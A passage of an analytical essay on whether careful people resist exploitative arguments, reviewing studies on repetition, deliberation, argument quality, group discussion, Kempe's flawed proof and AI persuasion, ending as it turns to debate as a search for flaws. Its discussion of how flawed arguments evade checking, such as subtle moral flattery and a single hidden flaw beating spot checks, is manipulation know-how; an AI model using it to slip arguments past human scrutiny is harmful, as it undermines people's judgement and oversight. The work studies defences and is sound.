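But people can adjust how much they rely on a cue. In an experiment with 4,947 participants, *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* found that repetition had a much smaller effect on people who saw mostly false statements than on people who saw mostly true ones. Most people in the first group showed no effect, and some began to treat repetition as a sign of falsehood. In three online experiments, *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) found that warnings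 also reduced the credibility that statements gained from repetition.

This kind of adjustment protects people best where deception is common. In a community of honest and careful thinkers, most arguments would be sincere and many would be good, so members would have reason to trust the usual cues. A rare argument that exploits those cues might work better there than where deception is common.

### What can be exaggerated in an argument?

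A more serious objection is that an argument is a series of separate steps, each of which either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. An experimenter can make an egg longer by any amount, but it is hard to say what a "bigger" argument would be.

In the gull experiments, the red rod looked little like a beak but had more of whatever the chicks responded to. This suggests that an argument exploiting readers would need more of some feature they respond to. It could be a feature of the whole argument, such as its simplicity, scope, surprise or moral flattery.

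**Simplicity.** Scientists and philosophers often prefer a theory with fewer basic principles. A moral theory on which only pleasure matters is simpler than one that lists ten kinds of good, and it may seem deeper for that reason. But a theory needs at least one principle, so this kind of simplicity can't be exaggerated much. People also don't always prefer simplicity. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred explanations that were longer, gave more causes, or added a label that explained nothing. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* also found that longer explanations satisfied people more. A manipulator could not be sure whether to make an argument simpler or more elaborate.

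A theory with wider scope, meaning one that explains more facts, is usually better, but an easy way to widen a theory's scope is to make it vaguer. One example is the theory that everyone always acts selfishly. On this theory, a woman who keeps her money is selfish, and one who gives it away is also selfish, because she must have wanted the pleasure of giving. The theory covers every possible action because it doesn't rule any out.

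Some theories can even explain the criticism they receive. Nguyen discusses a radio host who tells listeners that the liberal media will accuse him of lying. When the accusation comes, it fulfills his prediction, and listeners enjoy how easily his theory explains it. But reporters would also accuse him if he really were lying. If the accusation is 90% likely either way, it provides no evidence about his honesty. A theory's scope can grow almost without limit in this way, so of the four features, scope seems most like the loudness of a sound. Animals' responses often keep increasing as loudness rises beyond the familiar range.

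**Surprise.** A surprising conclusion can make an argument more enjoyable, especially if it follows from premises that everyone accepts. It also gives people a reason to think that one of the premises is false. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing can move. People found it very hard to say where his reasoning went wrong, but hardly anyone accepted his conclusion. Beyond some point, more surprise probably makes an argument less convincing. That point may be higher for conclusions about values, because people can't refute them by simple observation.

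**Moral flattery.** An argument can suggest that the people who accept it are kinder or braver than those who do not. Careful reasoners might be most tempted by the suggestion that accepting it takes the courage to follow an argument wherever it leads. The flattery need not appear in any of the argument's steps, so someone who checked each step could miss it. It would have to be subtle, because obvious flattery puts many people off. None of the experiments above tested moral flattery.

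Checking an argument's steps finds only faults in those steps. It would not have helped much in Nguyen's university, where staff could verify every calculation without asking whether the scores measured the right thing. Arguments about values often go wrong in a similar way, by leaving out something that matters.

### Affective death spirals

Yudkowsky's essay *Affective Death Spirals* (2007) proposes a way for an idea's appeal to grow in a reader's mind. It starts from the *halo effect*, the tendency to think well of a person or product in general after liking one thing about them. Suppose a man admires a theory because it solves one problem. His admiration makes him readier to believe that it solves a second. He then admires it more, which makes a third claim easier to accept, and he may end up applying the theory to everything.

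A simple model shows when this could continue indefinitely. Suppose each favourable claim the man accepts leads him to accept *r* more on average. If *r* is less than 1, the process eventually stops, and he accepts an average of 1/(1 − *r*) claims, including the first. That is 2 claims if *r* is 0.5, and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the process may never stop. A small increase in enthusiasm therefore adds few claims for a sceptical reader, but it could add many for someone whose *r* is already close to 1.

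The spiral would also help to answer the objection about separate steps. Each new claim is a single step, but the man's enthusiasm can rise gradually as he accepts more claims. And nobody has to design the exaggeration, because he produces it himself by finding new uses for the theory.

The halo effect is well established, but the spiral is a conjecture. The experiments on insight, neuroscience and repetition could not have detected one, because no participant spent weeks applying a theory to new cases. The spiral also occurs only if readers treat their enthusiasm for earlier claims as support for each new one. Careful readers might avoid this mistake, and the spiral should stall if they ask for separate evidence every time. It is hard to measure how often people ask for it once they love a theory.

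## Does more time to think protect a person?

With more time, a person can check an argument's steps, and an early feeling of conviction may fade. But people can also use the time to think up reasons for a view they already hold, which would make them more confident without making them more likely to be right.

### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists contrast deliberation with *intuition*, which is quick and automatic and often relies on cues. Deliberation can override intuition, and the Cognitive Reflection Test measures how readily people let it. One question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Anyone who checks the sum can see that the ball must cost 5 cents.

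Psychologists disagree about what deliberation does when the answer matters to someone's politics or identity. On the classical view, people believe false things because they don't think enough, so extra time should make their beliefs more accurate. On a rival view, called *motivated System 2 reasoning* ("System 2" means deliberation), people reason to defend what they already believe. Extra time should then drive political opponents further apart, and the best reasoners should be the most biased.

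### What attentive listeners respond to

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo apply a similar distinction to persuasion in their *elaboration likelihood model*. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. Listeners who are able and motivated to do this take the "central route", and whether they agree depends largely on the quality of the arguments. Others take the "peripheral route" and rely more on surface cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

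*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the model on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recorded speech in favour of requiring students to pass an exam in their main subject to graduate. Half learned that the university might introduce the exam the following year, when it could affect them, and the others that it might do so in ten years. The speech supposedly came either from a national commission led by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school. Its arguments were either strong, such as statistics on how test scores had recovered at universities with the exam, or weak, such as the story of a friend who had taken one and now had a prestigious job.

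The table gives the students' average support for the exam, in standard deviations. Students who heard no speech averaged −0.18.

| Speech | Exam might start next year | Exam might start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

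Among students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 standard deviations and an expert source by 0.1. Among the others, the expert source raised it by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. Later studies have mostly had similar results. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1983 experiment with a magazine advertisement that produced the same pattern, with a celebrity in place of the expert. It also describes a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter that combined 134 effects and broadly confirmed the model.

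The experiment shows that attentive listeners care less about who is speaking, but it doesn't show that they can tell a sound argument from one that merely seems sound. The researchers chose the strong arguments by trying out a pool of them on other people and picking those that prompted mostly favourable thoughts, rather than by examining their logic. An exploit would easily pass that test, and if it works on people's reasoning, paying more attention to it could make it more effective.

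The strong arguments in this experiment were probably sounder as well, since results from several universities are better evidence than one friend's career. But the students could not check the statistics. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* also points out that "argument quality" in these studies mixes how strongly an argument supports its conclusion with the appeal of the consequences it mentions. A listener who thinks hard about an attractive promise may like it more without having any more reason to believe it.

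A speaker can also interfere with careful listening. Petty and colleagues mention an experiment in which rhetorical questions got uninvolved listeners to think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of involved ones.

### Second thoughts about headlines

Researchers can test the effect of deliberation by recording people's judgements before and after they have had time to think. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) did this in *Fake news, fast and slow*, using political headlines from social media, half of them false. Participants first had seven seconds to say whether a headline was accurate while remembering a pattern of dots, which made it hard to think. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked to give a final answer.

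After thinking, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. They were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, and this bias was about the same size before and after thinking. Deliberation made people more accurate, as the classical view predicts, and did not widen the gap between the two parties' beliefs.

However, the quick first answer still affected the final one. Another group judged the headlines without first giving a quick answer. When a headline went against their politics, they were better at telling true from false than those who had guessed and then reconsidered. The same was true of politically neutral headlines in an earlier test. Someone who forms a hasty opinion of an argument may therefore gain less from returning to it than from reading it slowly in the first place.

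This experiment is the best evidence that extra time lets people check things, but headlines are unusually easy to check. A false headline often clashes with something the reader already knows, so a few more seconds are enough to notice that the story is absurd. The false headlines also fooled few people to begin with. An exploit that works on careful people would have to avoid obviously contradicting what they know.

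### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

Philosophers have more practice than almost anyone at reasoning slowly about values. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with doctorates, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to reflect before answering, consider arguments on both sides, and imagine other ways of describing each case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

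In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Programme A saves 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that under programme A, 600 people die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description was about saving people, and 79% did when it was about deaths. For non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

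The order of the questions mattered too. Participants rated how bad it would be to save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a track where it would kill one person. Some also rated pushing a man into its path to save the five. The two actions got equal ratings from 24% of those who saw the switch first and 45% of those who saw the push first. Philosophers were no less affected than other people, even if they specialised in ethics, knew these problems well or said they already had a stable opinion.

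Reflection did not measurably reduce any of these effects, although people told to reflect took about twice as long over their answers. On the first boxcar problem, their median time was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection did change their judgments, as 39% of those who reflected rated their two boxcar cases as equivalent, compared with 54% of the others.

One objection is that people might reasonably read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make programme A better than if it saved exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on these puzzles should know the numbers are meant to be exact, yet the wording affected them just as much. The pattern of answers also changed when people went on to a second scenario with the opposite wording, which shouldn't have happened if the wording itself carried the extra meaning.

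In an earlier study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, philosophers did better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so they are not simply bad at slow thinking. Slow thinking may help more on that test because people can check their answers. Anyone who says that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and find the mistake. A philosopher who chooses the gamble has no such mistake to find, because either choice is defensible. The bias appears only when a researcher compares people who read different descriptions, so no one who reads a single description can see it by rechecking their own reasoning.

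Seeing the other description seems to help. In the second scenario, people's choices were closer to an even split. They may have noticed that the wording was influencing them, or just wanted to be consistent with their first answer. Asking people to imagine a different description had no such effect.

Other research supports the same conclusion. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that experts' personalities still influenced their judgements about free will.

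These results concern the wording of cases rather than arguments, so they do not show that philosophers would fall for exploits. Philosophers would also spend more than 98 seconds on a question before publishing an answer. But many moral arguments start from judgements about cases like these. If the way an author describes a case produces the judgement, careful reasoning from it will carry the bias into the conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had seen signs of this in 2012, when the order of the cases affected which general principles philosophers endorsed. About 62% accepted one well-known principle after one order and 46% after the other. The later study did not find this effect (59% and 62%), but it did find that philosophers' views on a different principle depended on whether they had read about pushing the man or dropping him through a trapdoor. It is therefore unclear how far such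 biases usually spread from cases to principles.

### Reasoning for a side

The best-known evidence that deliberation can make bias worse comes from work by the legal scholar Dan Kahan. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults invented results from a study and asked what they meant. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the problem:

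| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to work out the last column for themselves. Crime was less likely to rise in the cities with gun control. Many people conclude that gun control increases crime because they compare 223 with 107 without accounting for the far larger number of cities with gun control in the table. In other versions, the researchers swapped the headings to reverse the correct answer, or presented the numbers as results for a skin cream.

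People with more *numeracy* (skill and care with numbers) did better on the skin cream problem. On gun control, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right if it favoured their side than if it favoured the other. The gap was 25 points for less numerate people. The researchers suggest that skilled people accept the tempting answer if they like it and do the arithmetic only if they don't. If so, people would check an exploit least carefully when they welcomed its conclusion.

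However, the extra bias among numerate people has been hard to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the site of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, disputes one of the failures, and Kahan has argued that a proper test needs a sample that represents the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues tested such a sample, of 2,355 people, on five political topics, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much when it did not.

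Even this smaller bias does not always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a similar test of 1,114 people on topics such as masks and vaccines. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever side the numbers supported. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, still describes the science as unsettled.

These studies compare people with different skills and don't test the effect of more time. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) tested that in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*. They gave about 1,200 Swedes similar tables on immigration and gender quotas and told half the participants to answer each problem within 45 seconds. The median time was 32 seconds in that group and 56 seconds in the other. The time limit made people about 18 percentage points less likely to answer correctly on immigration and about 7 points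 less likely on quotas. People also did worse when the correct answer went against their views, by 14 points on immigration and 13 on quotas. The time limit had no clear effect on this bias.

In both the Swedish experiment and the headline experiment, which used different tasks, extra time made people more accurate and left their political bias roughly unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that thinking longer generally makes people more partisan, at least over a minute or so.

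Thinking longer about one issue may make a person's attitude to it more extreme. Earlier work by Abraham Tesser suggested this, so Petty and colleagues hid the question about the exam among many others when they surveyed students who had heard no speech. A person who spends years on a moral theory has far more time to dwell on it than someone filling in a survey has to dwell on a question. They may also have published a defence of the theory and taught it, and so have much more to lose by changing their mind.

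### Does conviction fade?

Waiting could protect people even if they did no checking, provided that an exploit's effect wore off faster than a good argument's. Petty, Cacioppo and Robert Cialdini reviewed earlier research and concluded that changes of opinion that come from thinking about arguments tend to last and to affect behaviour, whereas those that come from surface cues tend to fade.

This is reassuring for someone who was impressed by a famous speaker, but less so for someone who thought through an exploit and found it convincing. That person formed their opinion through careful thought, which produces lasting beliefs, so waiting may do little to weaken it. None of the experiments on headlines, dilemmas or political data tested this, because none of them followed up with participants later. Some studies of AI persuasion did follow up, but they did not use arguments known to be exploits.

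People may also keep a conclusion after forgetting how they reached it. In the 1981 experiment, students who remembered more of the arguments were no more likely to agree with the speech. Their opinions seemed to depend on what they thought of the arguments when they heard them. Someone who returns to a question a year later may remember only that the case seemed strong, and would have to read it again to find the mistake.

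### Minutes and years

All of this evidence comes from very short periods of thought. People spent a median of 98 seconds on the first moral dilemma when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them to reflect, and 56 seconds on each table in the Swedish experiment when they had no time limit. The whole survey by Stagnaro and colleagues took about 11 minutes. A person who thought about one argument for an hour a day for a year would spend more than 13,000 times as long on it as the 98 seconds spent on the dilemma.

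That person could also do things that participants in these experiments could not. They could learn statistics, look up an author's sources, test a moral theory on hundreds of cases, or leave the question alone for a month and come back to it. They could also ask other people, whose help may matter more than the extra time. The short experiments probably understate what a determined person can achieve on questions where something can be checked, such as whether a statistic is real or a step in an argument follows.

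Extrapolating from the philosophers is much harder. They had years of training and often knew the problems in the study, and this did not measurably protect them. But probably few of them spent those years checking how wording affected their own answers. A better test would give people an argument about values with a well-hidden flaw, let them work on it for months, and record their opinions along the way.

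## Do discussion and outside scrutiny remove bad arguments?

Someone who rereads an argument alone may miss the same mistake every time. Other people know different facts and often want a different conclusion, so they are more likely to notice the mistake. How much they help depends on how well people judge what others tell them, and on whether anyone who spots a mistake can prove it to the rest.

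### Epistemic vigilance

People learn most of what they know from others, who can often gain by misleading them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that communication could not have stayed worthwhile unless listeners had some protection against deception. This protection, which they call *epistemic vigilance*, is the set of mental habits by which people test what others tell them. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them but also watch and adjust their path, mostly without noticing.

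Some of these habits concern the speaker. A good informant knows the subject and is willing to tell the truth about it. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who are kind and have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say something false. Other habits concern the message. Suppose you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Understanding her remark brings to mind how long doctors train, and you notice that either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor.

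Speakers can use an argument to show listeners who won't take their word for a claim that it fits things they already accept. Sperber and colleagues describe this as a way past a listener's defences. It helps honest speakers, but an exploit would have to work the same way, by making it seem incoherent to reject the conclusion.

If this account is right, exploits should be harder to find in argument than in perception. Nobody in nature gains from showing red rods to gull chicks, so there was no selection pressure to remove that weakness. Humans, however, have listened to people who gain by persuading them for as long as they have had language. Ancestors who believed any sufficiently clever speech would have been harmed repeatedly. A listener can also question the speaker.

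In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, suggests that early humans started out suspicious and became more open as they got better at telling good information from bad. He rejects the idea of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly became more suspicious. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who points to something for them, because they have little reason to trust one another, and early humans may have been similar. If so, people who can't judge a message would tend to ignore it. Failures of vigilance would then mostly make people stubborn, which protects them from exploits but also keeps them from accepting good arguments.

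### Judging one's own arguments and other people's

Mercier and Sperber's *argumentative theory of reasoning* is that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others and to judge others' arguments. They therefore expect someone making a case to look for points in its favour and settle for weak ones, because an unconvinced listener will say what is wrong and the speaker can then improve the case. They expect the same person to be much harder to satisfy as a listener.

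*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested this by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. Participants solved five short logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and a reason from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and reason as the other person's.

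In the first experiment, 56% of the participants who missed the switch rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments they had written for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers. In a second experiment, the figures were 69% and 43%.

People in the second experiment also gave a quick answer before writing a reason. Writing the reason led only 23 of 164 people to change their answer on the problem that the researchers later manipulated, and people were about as likely to give up a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). They were better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they thought somebody else had written them.

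People could reject an argument in this experiment just by sticking to the answer they thought they had given, so the overall rejection rate may exaggerate how critical they were. The difference in rejection rates between right and wrong answers is better evidence, though some people may have noticed a mistake by looking at the problem again without reading the argument closely.

About half the participants said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them. Those excluded had solved the problem correctly more often than the rest, so Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of those who remained were not paying much attention. The remaining participants accepted about a third of the arguments for wrong answers, even when they thought they were judging a stranger's work.

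A bigger reason for caution about exploits is that these participants believed they disagreed with the argument they were judging. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and were poor at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Extra readers may therefore add little scrutiny if they all agree with the conclusion.

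A speaker's reputation may matter less than one would expect once people are listening carefully. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predicted that respect for a speaker would affect how hard people try to follow an argument, but not how good they think it is once they have followed it. When they gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments. This fits the university exam experiment, where students with a stake in the matter cared much more about the arguments than about who was speaking.

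### Solving a puzzle together

The best evidence that discussion helps comes from a puzzle called the *Wason selection task*. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side.

Many people choose A and 4, but the correct answer is A and 7. A vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

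Only about 10% of people solve the task alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*. When the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil let students discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70% to 80% of them got it right.

Larger studies have found smaller gains. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) collected 500 online group chats about the task, with about three people in each. The share of people with the right answer rose from 11% before the chat to 33% afterwards. Among volunteers from a university psychology department, it rose from 19% to 57%.

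Groups could achieve much of this gain just by copying their best member. If 11% of people can solve the task alone, a random group of three has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.89³) of including at least one of them. If those people always convinced the others, about 30% of participants would end up with the right answer, close to the 33% that Karadzhov and colleagues found.

In 43.8% of the groups that ended with a correct answer, no member had found it alone, so these groups must have worked it out during the discussion. In some other groups, a member who knew the answer probably failed to convince the rest.

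Agreement was also a poor sign that a group was right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of these groups and found that 11% agreed on the right answer and 13% on a wrong one. The rescoring counted the last recorded choice of members who never spoke, so it understates how often the active members agreed.

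Shao then replayed the discussions with a language model in place of each person, starting from that person's original answer. When the model used its reasoning mode, 96% of groups reached full agreement, usually on the right answer. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", which made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. Nearly all the groups still agreed, but 74% of them now agreed on a wrong answer.

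People can learn from one another without cooperating. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* found that people learned the Wason task as well in competitive auctions as in ordinary group discussion. It attributes this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. People bidding on a moral theory would not get that feedback.

### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

Discussion can push a group further in the direction it already favoured, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew.

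In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. They did the same with residents of the more conservative Colorado Springs. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the answers people gave privately afterwards.

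This can happen without anyone using a bad argument. Suppose there are six good arguments for a policy and six against it. Five supporters meet. Each knows three of the arguments in favour, though not the same three, and they all know the same one against. By the end, each may know all six arguments in favour but still only one against. Even if they checked every argument and found no fault, their growing confidence would be no guide to the overall balance. Sperber and colleagues describe such groups as arguing against absent opponents.

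*Deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, are designed to prevent this. Organisers invite a random sample of the public and give everyone briefing materials that present each side's case. Participants discuss the issues in small mixed groups with trained moderators, and they put questions to experts who disagree with one another. They record their opinions privately before and after, and the groups do not have to reach a verdict. In 2019, about 500 American voters met for a long weekend at one such event, America in One Room. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had most divided them.

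The comparison suggests that discussion need not polarise people. It does not show which precaution made the difference, because deliberative polls change the membership, the materials and the rules at once. Opponents who move closer together may also be no closer to the truth. Organisers can balance only the arguments they know about. If the experts on both sides accept the same bad argument, the briefing materials may include it without a reply.

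### When nobody can prove the answer

Someone who has solved the Wason task can show the others why the answer is right. Anyone who doubts that the 7 matters can imagine an A on the back of it. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who studied problems of this kind, argued that groups do best when their members agree on how to judge an answer and those who are wrong can recognise the right one once they see it.

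Moral questions often lack both advantages. Suppose a philosopher argues that nothing matters except the total amount of happiness. A critic replies that this theory must be false, because it would make it right to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with slightly happier people. The philosopher may accept that conclusion and say it seems monstrous only because people are not used to it. Neither has broken a rule that both accept, so the critic has no equivalent of the 7 to point to.

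Discussion can still remove many bad moral and political arguments. Critics can show that a statistic is false, that two claims contradict each other or that a step does not follow, so an exploit that depended on one of these faults would be unlikely to last long among careful people. An exploit would be more likely to last if it rested on a disputed premise, a slanted description of a case or an important omission. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a fault of this kind among philosophers, whose judgments depended on how cases were worded even though philosophers had published criticism of one another's work on such cases for decades.

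Mercier's evidence that good arguments change minds comes largely from logical and mathematical problems with demonstrable answers. His main example of moral change is the growth in support for gay marriage, which he thinks owes a lot to conversations with friends, relatives and colleagues over many years. This is good evidence that discussion can change moral opinions, but anyone who concludes that it favoured the sounder arguments is relying on their own judgement of those arguments.

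### Expert scrutiny and Kempe's proof

Sperber and colleagues say that vigilance works best face to face. When an idea spreads through a large population, people often accept it because many others do, without asking whether those others had independent reasons. Sperber and colleagues call this vigilance "short-sighted". Institutions can partly make up for it. Courts have rules for questioning witnesses, and scientific journals ask experts to check papers for mistakes before publishing them.

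Even experts can miss a mistake for years. In 1879, the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the *four-colour theorem*, which says four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Mathematicians generally accepted his flawed proof for 11 years.

Kempe used the fact that every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. He would remove that country, colour the rest of the map and put the country back. If its neighbours had only three colours among them, he could give it the fourth. Otherwise, he had to recolour part of the map to free a colour.

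Suppose the country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around its border. Kempe looked at the red neighbour and every country you can reach from it by crossing only red and green countries. Swapping red and green throughout this chain creates no clashes and turns the red neighbour green, so the country in the middle can be red.

This fails if the chain reaches the green neighbour, because that neighbour would turn red. But the chain then separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe could swap blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour, which frees blue.

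A country with five neighbours sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap was safe by itself, and Kempe assumed he could make both. In 1890, the mathematician Percy Heawood produced a map on which the two chains interfere, so making both swaps gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

Kempe's proof had several features that would help an exploit. The method was clever and easy to picture, and because it worked for four neighbours, readers had some reason to expect it to work for five. Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone, and he acknowledged the mistake. The theorem was also true, although nobody proved it until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on Kempe's ideas and used a computer.

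Scrutiny eventually worked, but under unusually good conditions. The proof was short enough for one person to check, its readers were trained to find mistakes, and a single map was enough to show that it failed. The case is also famous because someone found the error, whereas false arguments that still convince everyone don't appear in histories of corrected mistakes.

### Beliefs that turn criticism into support

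Some belief systems include a general reply to criticism. A psychoanalyst may treat a patient's denial as a sign of repression, and a believer in psychic powers may explain that they fail when sceptics are watching. Conspiracy theorists sometimes take a lack of evidence as proof of a thorough cover-up. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman argue that such *self-sealing* systems are much more resilient than they look. People are already good at explaining away unwelcome evidence, and these systems give them explanations to use.

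Treating every possible reaction to a theory as support for it violates the rules of probability. Suppose a woman is 50% confident in a theory, and would become 60% confident if critics objected to it and 55% confident if they stayed silent. Her present confidence should equal the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each reaction is. That average must be at least 55%, so she can't consistently be 50% confident now.

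In one sense, a self-sealing system exploits scrutiny. People have good reason to trust a view that has survived many objections. But a view with a ready-made answer to every objection will also survive them, and each new attack can make it look better tested.

However, these answers mostly work on people who already believe. An outsider who is told that his doubts prove he has been brainwashed is more likely to be annoyed than persuaded. A self-sealing system is therefore better at keeping followers than at attracting them, so something else has to draw them in first.

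Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may commit themselves to a doctrine they only half understand because it marks them as members of a group. A claim that outsiders could easily check or accept would be less useful for this. If people hold a belief to belong, showing that the argument for it is bad may make little difference to them, so the belief's persistence need not mean that the argument exploited their reasoning.

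A careful society could not reject every argument that casts doubt on critics' motives, because critics are sometimes biased. Scientists were right to distrust research that tobacco companies paid for, and abolitionists were right to distrust slave owners' defenses of slavery. Someone making an argument about values might warn that comfortable people will resist its conclusion. The warning could be fair, or it could be a way to make readers discount every objection. Readers who stop listening to critics become a like-minded group, and further discussion may only make them more extreme.

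### Persuaders of more than ordinary skill

Epistemic vigilance evolved among human speakers of ordinary skill, so it may not protect people against much better persuaders. Natural selection could not prepare people for speakers who did not yet exist, just as it could not prepare birds for eggs far larger than any they had met.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) makes a more specific version of this objection. It agrees with Mercier that people are hard to deceive in human communication, and explains why. A person who speaks fluently and confidently has a reputation to lose, has interests that others can take into account, and faces consequences for being wrong too often. Fluency and confidence therefore stay linked to reliability in people, but an AI system can produce both whether or not what it says is correct.

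*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that making chatbots useful may give them features that bypass people's vigilance. Evidence about human vigilance is mixed. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people weighed advice much as an ideal reasoner would, allowing for what the adviser knew and wanted. It also cites a study in which listeners failed to guard against speakers who exploited what listeners infer beyond the literal words.

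Mercier discussed very persuasive AI systems with 80,000 Hours around late 2023. He mainly argued that attention is scarce. A complicated moral case may take a whole book, he said, and even if an AI system wrote the most persuasive book in the world, hardly anyone would read it. He also expected people to keep asking who vouches for a claim, and to stop changing their minds if they noticed they were easy to trick. When the interviewer compared misinformation to junk food, Mercier answered that people resist even junk food better than one might expect, since overweight people typically eat only about 10% too much. He added that he did not know much about language models.

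Attention now looks like a weaker defence than it did then. Mercier thought that a philosopher such as Peter Singer would persuade far more readers by talking to each of them and answering their objections, but he doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale. AI chatbots can, and they have already outdone expert human persuaders, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026).

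Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that AI systems persuade the same way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. If so, that is some comfort, because listeners can check the evidence and the arguments. But it also means that an exploit from an AI system would take the same form as a good argument, and listeners would have to tell them apart.

Mercier's point about reputation is more promising. A society could require a person or institution to vouch for every important argument, and trust them less if the argument turned out to be bad. This works well in journalism, where rival newspapers can expose a false report. But people might never find out that an argument about values was bad, and those who had vouched for it would then keep their reputation.

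## Can a false argument be too hard to check?

Kempe's proof was short enough for one mathematician to read, yet its error went unnoticed for 11 years. Other arguments run to hundreds of pages and are much harder to check than to write.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and its author got exactly one wrong, perhaps by accident. A judge with time to check 20 steps, chosen at random, has a 2% chance of finding the bad one. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance.

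If 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, a judge who checked 20 would find at least one error almost two times in three. Spot checks are good at exposing sloppy arguments but rarely catch a carefully built one with a single fatal flaw. They can even make such an argument more convincing, because a judge who has found 20 steps correct will tend to trust the other 980.

A critic can make the judge more likely to find the mistake. If she knows that step 617 of a thousand-step argument is wrong, the judge only has to check that step. If she can tell only which half of the argument contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on, she will reach a single step in about ten rounds, or about 20 for an argument with a million steps.

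### Debate as a search for flaws

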